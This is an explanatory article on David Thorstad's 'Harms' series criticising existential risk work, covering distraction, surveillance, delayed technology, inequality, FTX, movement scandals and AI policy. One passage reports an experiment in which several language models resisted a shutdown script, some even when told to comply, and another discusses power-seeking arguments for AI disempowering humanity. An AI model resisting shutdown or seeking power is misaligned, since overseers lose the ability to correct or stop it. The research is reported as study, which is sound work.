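# David Thorstad's "Harms" Series: The Costs of Existential Risk Work and of Effective Altruism

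## What is the "Harms" series, and who writes it?

"Harms" is a series of posts by the philosopher David Thorstad on his blog, Reflective Altruism. In it, he examines the damage that efforts to reduce existential risk may do, such as by drawing attention away from other problems or slowing useful technology. He published the first four parts in 2024. By then the blog had thirteen series, most of them about effective altruism, the movement that did much to turn existential risk into a cause for donors and researchers.

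### Basic terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and acts on them. *Find the best ways to help others*, on the movement's website, describes EA as both a research project and a community. Its followers give to malaria charities, campaign for farmed animals and work to reduce threats to humanity's survival.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, takes the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who refers to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the lasting destruction of its prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation could recover. Existential risk mitigation is work meant to lower these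 risks, including efforts to control biological weapons, prevent nuclear war and make artificial intelligence safe.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 10 lives. Very large stakes can therefore make up for very small probabilities, and much of the case for longtermism depends on this.

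Longtermism is the view that in many decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) defend a demanding version of this view. They take the cost-effectiveness of antimalarial bednets as a rough upper limit on the good that a unit of spending can do in the near future. They argue that the expected number of future beings is vast, and that society can influence the far future enough to exceed that limit, partly through work on existential risk. If they are right, the ordinary costs of such work, which are the subject of "Harms", are very small compared with its benefits.

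### David Thorstad

Thorstad studied philosophy and mathematics at Haverford College and earned a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard. Thorstad came to Oxford in 2020 and worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for foundational questions about how to do the most good, which also published Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In 2023 Thorstad moved to Vanderbilt University as an assistant professor. The Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *David Thorstad* also lists Thorstad as a senior research affiliate at the Oxford institute. Thorstad also works on bounded rationality, the study of what reason requires of agents with limited time and brainpower.

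This is an insider's career in many respects. Thorstad has spoken at the movement's conferences, consulted for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and won prizes for posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Thorstad also accepts, or is sympathetic to, most of the philosophy that usually leads people to longtermism:

- consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results
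- totalism, on which a world is better the more well-being it contains in total, so that extra happy lives improve it
- fanaticism, on which a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a modest good that is certain
- the maximisation of expected value.

In his December 2024 *Blog update*, Thorstad recalls that many people at Oxford in 2020 thought this package of views led almost inevitably to longtermism. His research aims to show that it need not. He disagrees with longtermists about how high existential risk is, how much good it does to reduce it, and how many decisions the far future should settle. Because he is a consequentialist, he can't dismiss longtermism by rejecting consequentialism, so he has to argue over the probabilities and the arithmetic.

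Thorstad doubts the arguments that AI poses a large risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the claim that advanced AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity in the process. That claim relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, including power, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals, but denies that an AI system would therefore pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for existential risk needs a much stronger premise, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of AI systems would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically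 disempower humanity.

Some researchers have tried to support the premise with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model of decision-making, keeping options open tends to be the best policy. More precisely, whatever rewards are assigned to the states an agent can reach, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards among the states favour the choice with more options as the choice with fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

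Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents should go there, which would make the danger easy to fix. A clever agent might instead see that entering Dreamland amounts to being shut down, but then the number of options is not a good guide to what a clever agent would do. Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's values does not show what values it could easily have acquired in training. Similarly, there are many ways to harm an old lady at a road crossing and few ways to help her, but this does not mean that a decent person could easily have been a mugger.

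These are objections to particular arguments, and they don't settle how large the risk is. Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. To show that language models understand the limits of an instruction, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect all living people with tumours in order to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its response is good evidence that it could recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act with real tools and a task to finish.

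The paper on shutdown deals with behaviour. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, then warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear, and that one study of a task with no serious harm at stake cannot show what would happen in a catastrophe.

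The same paper's second conclusion is close to the theme of "Harms". Thorstad argues that technical methods for making AI systems accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the systems perform worse. Whether the methods are worth this loss in performance depends on how likely the systems are to resist shutdown without them.

### The blog

Thorstad launched the blog in December 2022 with four series. In the launch post, *New blog*, Thorstad said the aim was to drive positive change within and around effective altruism, and denied wanting to ridicule the movement or persuade people to leave it. Thorstad also promised long discussions that draw on academic research, written by someone who shares many of the movement's views and methods.

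The blog was originally called Ineffective Altruism. One early commenter complained that the name didn't suit posts that seemed to defend views common in the movement. In an earlier *Blog update*, Thorstad (2023) wrote that the name "hit much harder" than intended and gave readers the wrong idea of how serious the blog was. It also overlapped with an online debate that Thorstad had not known about and wanted no part in. By May 2023 the blog was called Reflective Altruism. It moved to a matching web address in 2024, the same year Thorstad went from posting weekly to posting every two weeks.

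Each series develops one theme over several posts, often of 3,000 to 5,000 words each. Some of them summarise Thorstad's academic papers, including one on the singularity hypothesis (the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people) and one on errors in calculating the value of existential risk mitigation. Thorstad names no such paper behind "Harms", so readers should not give it the same standing as the journal articles. On an EA Forum profile, Thorstad describes academic papers as the main work and the blog as outreach, and in the December 2024 update Thorstad rates much of the academic work as significantly better than the blogging.

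According to Thorstad, leading journals reject these academic papers most often because referees or editors think the positions being criticized are too weak to deserve a reply. He says an editor at one journal rejected the paper on power-seeking theorems partly out of fear that a critique would lend the theorems legitimacy. Thorstad is the only source here for these exchanges, but they suggest that he is in the odd position of writing for one audience that finds his criticism unwelcome and another that finds it unnecessary.

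In a request on the funding platform Manifund, Thorstad estimated that the blog cost about $550 a year, for web hosting, Twitter and software that turns posts into audio, and asked for $1,000 to cover two years. Thorstad warned possible donors that, to anyone who thinks near-term existential risk is very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born." The request passed its target within twelve hours. Austin Chen, who offered the largest grant, disagreed with Thorstad on many points but thought the work helped keep longtermist causes honest.

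Thorstad has also disclosed a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, for a paper called "What power-seeking theorems do not show". The 2026 paper on instrumental convergence covers much of the same ground, and its abstract opens in almost the same words. Any influence from the grant would push against the funded paper's conclusion, since the fund is concerned with existential risk and the paper attacks one of the main arguments that AI poses such a risk.

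### The posts and their neighbours

The four parts that Thorstad published in 2024 cover:

- Part 1: distraction from other pressing issues
- Part 2: surveillance
- Part 3: delayed technological development
- Part 4: inequality.

The premise, as Thorstad puts it in his update, is that efforts to mitigate existential risk have "important benefits but also identifiable harms". This claim is modest, since it does not say that the harms outweigh the benefits. Someone who thinks existential risk mitigation is the best possible use of money could accept it without changing their donations. An argument for changing priorities would also have to estimate both the benefits and the harms.

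In December 2024, Thorstad hoped to add posts on two more harms, regulatory capture and opportunity cost. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms or groups it is meant to control. Opportunity cost is the good that money, time or attention would have done in its best alternative use.

Other parts of the blog grew after that. "Exaggerating the risks", in which Thorstad argues that many estimates of existential risk are too high, had reached Part 17 in December 2024. An unofficial account that reposts Thorstad's work shared Part 20 on the EA Forum on 1 January 2026, according to a listing on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum. The mirror's listing for the following week includes a post from another series, "Epistemics", and nothing from "Harms". One week of reposts is weak evidence of whether "Harms" has grown, so the list of four parts is reliable only up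 to December 2024.

The blog covers the effective altruism movement's scandals in series other than "Harms". "Belonging" is about who feels welcome in the movement, and includes posts on an email by Bostrom and on *TIME* magazine's investigation of sexual harassment. "Human biodiversity", named after a recent form of race science, covers the influence of those ideas on the movement and on communities close to it. Thorstad describes that series, too, as partly about harms, in this case those of debating and promoting race science. "Billionaire philanthropy" is about where the movement's largest donors get their wealth and how much influence they should have in a democracy.

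Other critics add to the confusion by using the word "harms" more broadly. In the journal *Radical Philosophy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) mentions longtermism's ties to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then calls on critics to expose its "material harms". Crary also contributed to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a book of critical essays that Thorstad discusses in a separate series. Her criticism is more fundamental than Thorstad's, because she treats longtermism as a toxic ideology that gets in the way of struggles for social change, while he shares much of the movement's philosophy and wants to improve its conclusions.

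All four topics in "Harms" concern harms that could occur without anyone behaving badly. Fraud and harassment violate the effective altruism movement's own standards, so an effective altruist can condemn them without changing any priorities. Surveillance and slower technology are harder to set aside in that way, because they could result from existential risk work that goes as planned.

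## What harms does the series attribute to existential risk work?

Thorstad's *Blog update* describes each of the four harms in only a phrase. He discussed distraction and inequality at more length in October 2025, on the podcast Into AI Safety. The best-known arguments about surveillance and delay are Nick Bostrom's, and those in Thorstad's posts may differ.

### Distraction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by four researchers, is one of the few critiques to explain how a focus on extinction would distract from other dangers. People and institutions can attend to only a few things at once. They also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on one topic. If that topic is human extinction, regulators and researchers have less time for dangers such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

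Most critics worry more narrowly about the harm that AI already does through biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. AlgorithmWatch makes a milder case in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of AI models already in use. Extinction has gained a place on the political agenda. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that answers the *Nature* editorial, notes that the subject had come up at the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The distraction argument holds only if other subjects have also lost their place on the agenda.

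Thorstad's complaint is mostly about money. On the podcast he said that movements like effective altruism had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, "if not billions", from saving lives at about $5,000 each to paying expensive salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford for people working on AI safety. The lower end of his range is easier to support. Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, put total AI safety funding in 2024 at about $180 million, including about $136 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave just over twice as much to global health and wellbeing. At $5,000 a life, $180 million would save 36,000 people if health charities could use all of it at that price and the donors would otherwise have given it to them.

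He also objects that funders and researchers have narrowed the term "AI safety" to extinction, when it could also cover military uses of AI or the mass theft of information by foreign governments. He thinks this makes it harder for people working on the other dangers to get money and attention. He adds that a focus on speculative risks sometimes comes at the expense of concern about authoritarian politics today.

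Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, tested the narrower worry. The study appeared on the EA Forum on 21 December 2023, after a spring in which the release of GPT-4 and two public statements by AI researchers had put extinction in the news. It draws on five kinds of evidence:

- **Policies.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. On the other side, three of the four roundtables about risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to existential risk.
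- **Search interest.** Grunewald modelled Google searches for 14 topics from January 2022, allowing for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.
- **Followers.** Advocates of AI ethics gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. At least three of them, including the linguist Emily Bender, saw sudden jumps.
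- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** People rarely accuse those who warn of climate catastrophe of distracting from overfishing or the loss of birds. Grunewald gave this parallel little weight, because hardly any environmentalists care only about near-term damage.

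Grunewald concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far, but called each strand of evidence weak on its own. Grunewald admits that the search model leaves out likely common causes. Only four of the model's 14 estimates are clearly different from zero, two of them positive (Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League) and two negative (copyright and "AI ethics" itself). Grants take months to arrange, so those of August 2023 may reflect earlier decisions. A bigger problem is that interest in all AI topics was growing, so work on present harms could have gained money and followers but still gained less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Grunewald also disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the existential risk camp than to its critics.

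An experiment can avoid the problem of growing interest because it compares similar people at the same moment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated possible outcomes of AI. The extinction stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

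One result did suggest that the extinction stories distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, their readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the AI safety side, uses this study to argue that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That goes too far, because a survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget can't fund every project, and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding,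 expertise and regulators' attention.

Neither study tests Thorstad's point about malaria and poverty, but it hardly needs a test, since a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. The dispute is over whether the donors chose well. Greaves and MacAskill would say they did, because they think work on the far future can do more good than bednets.

### Surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. By luck, nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and a large industrial effort. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home.

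The argument from there to surveillance has four steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some invention will eventually put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups.
2. Among billions of people, at least a few will want to use it.
3. Punishing them afterwards comes too late, so the authorities have to stop every attempt in advance.
4. To do that, they need to know what everyone is doing, in every country and in real time.

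Partial surveillance would not be enough. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, that would be 800 people in a population of eight billion, and a police force that stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software detects something suspicious.

Bostrom himself warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on every part of life, and make people guarded and conventional because they know that everything they say is on record. Surveillance meant to reduce one existential risk could also increase another, since a regime might use it to make itself permanent. That could count as an existential catastrophe, because the definition includes the lasting destruction of humanity's prospects.

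Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends any of this. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, says he argues that extreme, ubiquitous surveillance is needed. Some readers on the EA Forum called this a mischaracterisation because his argument is conditional, holding that people should consider stronger policing and global governance to the extent that the world is vulnerable in this way. Others replied that Bostrom had made "turnkey totalitarianism" the centrepiece of public interviews. They also pointed to a closing passage in which he asks readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation".

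The defenders are right about the paper's logic, but the critics have a point about its likely effect. An official who already believes that the world is vulnerable will read a conditional argument as advice. Still, the harm has not happened yet. No government makes its citizens wear such a device, and ordinary state surveillance has grown for reasons that have little to do with Bostrom.

Effective altruists have also attacked the argument itself. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance and concludes that, as things stand, it is not a good idea. One objection in the paper is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but this is weaker than it seems because a single attacker could be enough if the weapon were destructive and easy to make. A second, more damaging objection is that Bostrom's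 argument assumes technology will go on developing, and it isn't clear that people have to accept this. If governments could hold back the few most dangerous inventions, they would have much less need to watch everyone. Holding back technology also has drawbacks, which Thorstad discusses in the third part of his series.

### Delayed technology

Slowing down a dangerous technology also postpones its benefits. If a safety rule delays advanced AI by a year, the medical treatments that AI would have helped discover may also arrive a year later. Some people who would have lived to receive them will die first. About 60 million people die each year, so even a short delay to a major medical advance could lead to many deaths.

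Bostrom develops this point most fully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In one simple case, people have an average of about 40 years left. A superintelligence that went well would cure ageing and give them about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy young adult. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it gives each person an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below about 97%.

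This case compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Most people who favour caution want to wait until it is safer, and whether waiting is better depends on how much a delay would improve safety. Bostrom's fuller models include this possibility, and under many of their assumptions the best plan is to move quickly towards the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

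A rough calculation on the same assumptions shows how much the level of risk matters. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so for people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by more than about 0.7% of its present level. If the risk is 20%, a year of safety work has to reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%, which sounds achievable. If the risk is only 1%, a year's work has to remove about 70% of it. So people who think AI is very dangerous can accept that delay causes deaths and still favour a pause, while people who think it is fairly safe should find those deaths hard to justify.

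The result also depends on whose interests are counted. A longtermist would include everyone who might live in the future. Those people would lose everything if humanity died out, but very little if superintelligence arrived a year late. On that view, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the wait.

Thorstad can't make much use of Bostrom's figures because he doubts that AI will soon become vastly more intelligent than people. He said on Into AI Safety that those who fear extinction and those who want to speed AI up share the same very optimistic assumption about its progress. Without that assumption, a delay means that some ordinary progress, such as a drug or a vaccine, arrives later, rather than that anyone loses 1,400 years of life. But the benefit of the delay also shrinks, because less powerful AI is less likely to destroy humanity. The case for this harm is therefore strongest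 where a rule clearly slows useful research and the risk it guards against is small or doubtful.

### Inequality

The update does not explain how existential risk work would increase inequality. Thorstad did describe one way on the podcast, though he did not present it as a summary of Part 4. He said that donors who buy malaria nets for poor countries, or send cash to people there, move wealth from rich places to poor ones, while donors who fund a research lab in California probably add to the concentration of wealth and power. He also said that when very large funders enter a small academic field, researchers there start saying what the funders want to hear.

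An obvious objection is that these sums are too small to have much effect on global inequality. By Haimes's figures, private investment in AI came to about $150 billion in 2024, more than 800 times the funding for AI safety. If every safety researcher in California had worked for nothing, the world's wealth would have been distributed almost the same way. When Haimes raised the difference in scale, Thorstad answered that effective altruists claim to want to do the most good with each extra dollar, so they need a very good reason to move money away from proven ways of helping the poor. This is a fair demand about how well they spend their money, but it doesn't show that their spending has made the world noticeably less equal.

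Longtermists have their own reason to care about inequality, even if they don't value equality for its own sake. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Andreas Schmidt and Daan Juijn (2021) find a good case for reducing inequality over the short and medium term. They also argue, more speculatively by their own account, that greater inequality could raise existential risk. For example, unequal societies may have less trust and weaker institutions, and so cope worse with dangers that call for cooperation. If they are right, existential risk work that widened inequality would undo some of its own benefit.

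The salaries of safety researchers are unlikely to have such an effect, but regulation might if only the largest AI companies could afford to comply and smaller rivals dropped out.

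## What harm is linked to FTX, community conduct and influence on AI policy?

Other series on Thorstad's blog cover the events that have most hurt effective altruism's reputation. Influence on AI policy is closer to the subject of "Harms", since Thorstad hoped to add a post on regulatory capture.

### FTX and the power of donors

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who said he was making money to give it away. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them, because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of their money to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

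The sentencing judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. Customers later got back more than most had expected. In October 2024 a bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay nearly all of them at least 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Part of the money came from shares in the AI company Anthropic, which FTX had bought for $500 million and the administrators sold for about $1.3 billion. But cryptocurrency prices were very low at the time of the filing, so a customer who had held bitcoin received far less than the coins were worth by 2024.

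Charities lost money too. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2022) reported that the collapse had wiped out billions of dollars that Bankman-Fried had set aside for good causes. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* estimates that FTX had handed over much less, $190 million for philanthropy and $93 million for politics. A charity that loses a promised grant is no worse off than if the donor had never existed, unless it has already hired staff or made plans around the money. Yascha Mounk writes in *The Problem with Effective Altruism* that most of the movement's core institutions had come to rely on Bankman-Fried's giving. Zachary Robinson, who led the charity Effective Ventures US through the crisis and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), recalls the loss of tens of millions of dollars and years of people's work.

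The movement helped shape Bankman-Fried's career. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recounts that William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried for lunch in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate. Bankman-Fried went to a Wall Street trading firm, worked at CEA and then moved into cryptocurrency. FTX later gave money to the movement. MacAskill sat on the board of FTX's Future Fund until 2022, and Mounk notes that the fund gave $30 million to a British charity whose board MacAskill chaired.

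None of this shows that anyone in the movement knew about the fraud. Some critics blame the movement's ideas instead. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who asked whether the collapse was effective altruism's moral philosophy "brought to its logical conclusion". Someone who counts only results might reason that a gamble with other people's money is worth taking if the winnings would save enough lives. MacAskill answered in *A personal statement on FTX* that the movement had stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried misused customers' money, he had not listened. A careful consequentialist would also have to count the people who lose their savings when such a gamble fails. Bankman-Fried may still have thought the gamble was justified, but one offender's case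 can't show that ideas shared by thousands of others make fraud more likely.

The evidence that the movement's institutions failed to look closely enough is stronger. People who left Alameda in 2018 later told reporters that they had warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct. Those warnings gave the leaders a reason not to hold him up as a model, though they can't have been about FTX customers' deposits, because FTX did not exist yet. Robinson says the community "extended trust too easily and too fast". He said this after Manifund, which once funded Thorstad's blog, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who had gone to prison for her part in the fraud. Robinson objected and said CEA would stop offering Manifund things like recruiting booths at its events, but he could not overrule the decision, because nobody runs effective altruism as a whole.

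Thorstad's "Billionaire philanthropy" deals with donors more generally. One part considers the moral limits that may follow from how a donor got rich, and another covers extravagant spending. Jacobine (2024), in *Billionaire philanthropy (Part 7)*, shared Thorstad's summary of a post on donors' discretion. Thorstad writes that effective altruists follow the evidence in theory, but in practice a few people decide what gets funded. Recently this was Bankman-Fried, and now it is Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Open Philanthropy. Using examples from ancient Rome and America's Gilded Age, he suggests that philanthropists find it hard to criticise the systems that made them rich. They also tend to apply their own industry's methods to very different problems.

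The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad was psychologising his opponents instead of arguing for a better use of the money. Chappell wrote that one could use the same method to dismiss Thorstad as a humanities professor under pressure from left-wing colleagues. Another commenter, Jason, replied that conflicts of interest matter more when outsiders can't check the reasoning. Jason contrasted chess players, whose moves anyone can examine, with large donors, who often decide on private information. A third commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded criminal justice reform when few others in the movement cared about it, so its donors may have pulled the movement to the left.

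FTX exposed a simpler problem. When a few donors supply most of the money, one bankruptcy can disrupt funding for dozens of charities in the same week, regardless of anyone's psychology.

### Harassment and racism

In February 2023 TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and with people they had told at the time. The women partly blamed the movement. More than 70% of its members were men, and in the San Francisco Bay Area many members worked, lived and slept together, so the man a woman complained about might also be her landlord or a possible funder.

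Some of those accused, including the former co-leader of a shared house in San Francisco, denied the allegations. In another case, the main facts are undisputed. A woman flown to Britain for a job interview found she was expected to stay at the home of an influential man in the movement, who told her something sexual about himself. In *A statement and an apology*, he identified himself as the man and said he had made significant mistakes. One of the women, who writes under the name Lucretia, later published her own account in *Why I Spoke to TIME Magazine*, which she called free of "media distortions".

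Julia Wise, who handled complaints at CEA, told TIME that she received about 20 a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was to blame for a problem found throughout society. Without a list of members, nobody can say whether harassment is more common in effective altruism than elsewhere. TIME's investigation is better evidence that people in the movement handled some complaints badly.

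A later case at CEA supports that point. *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026 by a former employee named Frances, describes a document that a colleague sent to managers in November 2024. It contained a sexualised account of Frances's rape, which had happened outside work. At least 11 of about 50 employees had access to the document, and senior leaders who received it did nothing for nine months. After Frances complained, an outside lawyer found that the document was harassment, but CEA expected her to keep working in the same office as its author. She resigned and appealed. A second investigator found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

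Robinson, one of the recipients of the document, apologised. He explained that the colleague had submitted it to the personnel department as a complaint, and that staff focused on the complaint and missed the harm in the rest of the document. The colleague has left CEA. Frances doubts that new policies will help, because CEA had already rewritten its harassment policy after mishandling an earlier case. She still likes effective altruism, and gave $500 of her settlement to GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement.

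The fourth part of Thorstad's "Belonging" covers the TIME investigation, and the first three cover an email that Nick Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996. In it, he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in January 2023, when the email was about to become public. He repudiated the email but left the question of genetic differences between groups to others, and many readers did not consider this a proper retraction. CEA issued a statement condemning his words, and some EA Forum users called for him to step down as director of his Oxford institute.

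Thorstad's "Human biodiversity" series covers more recent events, including Manifest, a yearly forecasting conference in Berkeley, California. Many effective altruists attend it, though no central body of the movement runs it. In 2023 the organisers invited Richard Hanania, a writer who had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier and has since disavowed them. After protests they changed his talk to a book signing, but invited him back as a special guest in 2024. Thorstad lists disputed speakers at every Manifest from 2023 to 2026. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee's account, counts eight special guests with links to eugenics or race science at Manifest and a sister event.

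The guest lists are on record, but it is less clear how far effective altruism is responsible for them. Gaensbauer (2024), in *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, notes that race science is not a usual topic for the movement or any of its causes. Thorstad finds it less influential there than among rationalists, an overlapping community devoted to clear reasoning. But a movement can lose people over views that most of its members reject. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* describes its author's shame at admitting to being an effective altruist in polite company, partly because of a trend towards tolerating such ideas.

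### Influence on AI policy

The movement's influence on AI policy comes mainly from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, most of it for AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies to advise on AI and other technologies.

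These fellowships give donors some influence over which experts lawmakers hear from. Critics who allege regulatory capture go further and claim that the resulting rules serve the leading AI companies. Safety testing and legal advice cost roughly the same whatever the size of the firm. If they cost $5 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that brings in $10 billion. Rules that the big companies helped to write could therefore protect them from competition in the name of safety.

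Supporters of regulation reply that they aim safety rules at the largest developers. In 2024, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies don't usually fight laws that protect them from competition, so their opposition counts against the general form of the charge.

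A narrower claim of regulatory capture is still plausible, because a rule that burdens every leading company can suit the one that already does most of what it requires. After SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic also has close ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization" and says its stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. These ties create a conflict of interest, but to establish capture, a critic would need to show that donors or their grantees shaped a rule to favour Anthropic, and nothing in SB 1047 fits that description.

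Jacobin instead complains that safety research helps companies build stronger AI. For instance, training models on human feedback has made them perform much better without solving the problem of making them safe. This complaint is in tension with the worry that existential risk work delays useful technology. The movement could speed up research with one grant and slow it with another, but the effects would partly cancel out.

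By late 2026 effective altruism was under attack from both left and right. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published its article on 23 November, soon after Anthropic's shares began trading and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It reported disillusionment with Anthropic even among effective altruists. In October, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, by the former diplomat Abi Olvera (2026), said that the Trump administration was singling out effective altruism and AI safety, and reproduced a September post from the Department of War. Olvera adds that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, and that it is becoming a separate movement. If so, effective altruism will have less and less say over what AI safety groups ask of governments.

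### The movement's record

Torres, who once worked in existential risk research, goes much further than Thorstad and calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. Some of the evidence is solid. Effective Ventures bought a manor house near Oxford to host conferences, for $18.5 million by Torres's figure, and Bankman-Fried lived in a $35 million penthouse while admirers praised his modest habits. Torres also claims that MacAskill and others lied about those habits, but the price of the penthouse doesn't show what they knew.

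Jacobin's accusation that effective altruism mostly funds its own members has the same weakness. The grant figures show where the money went, but not that donors wanted to provide for their friends, since anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone will want to pay AI researchers. The article also treats Anthropic's huge valuation as a sign that AI safety no longer lacks money, although investors are mainly funding products.

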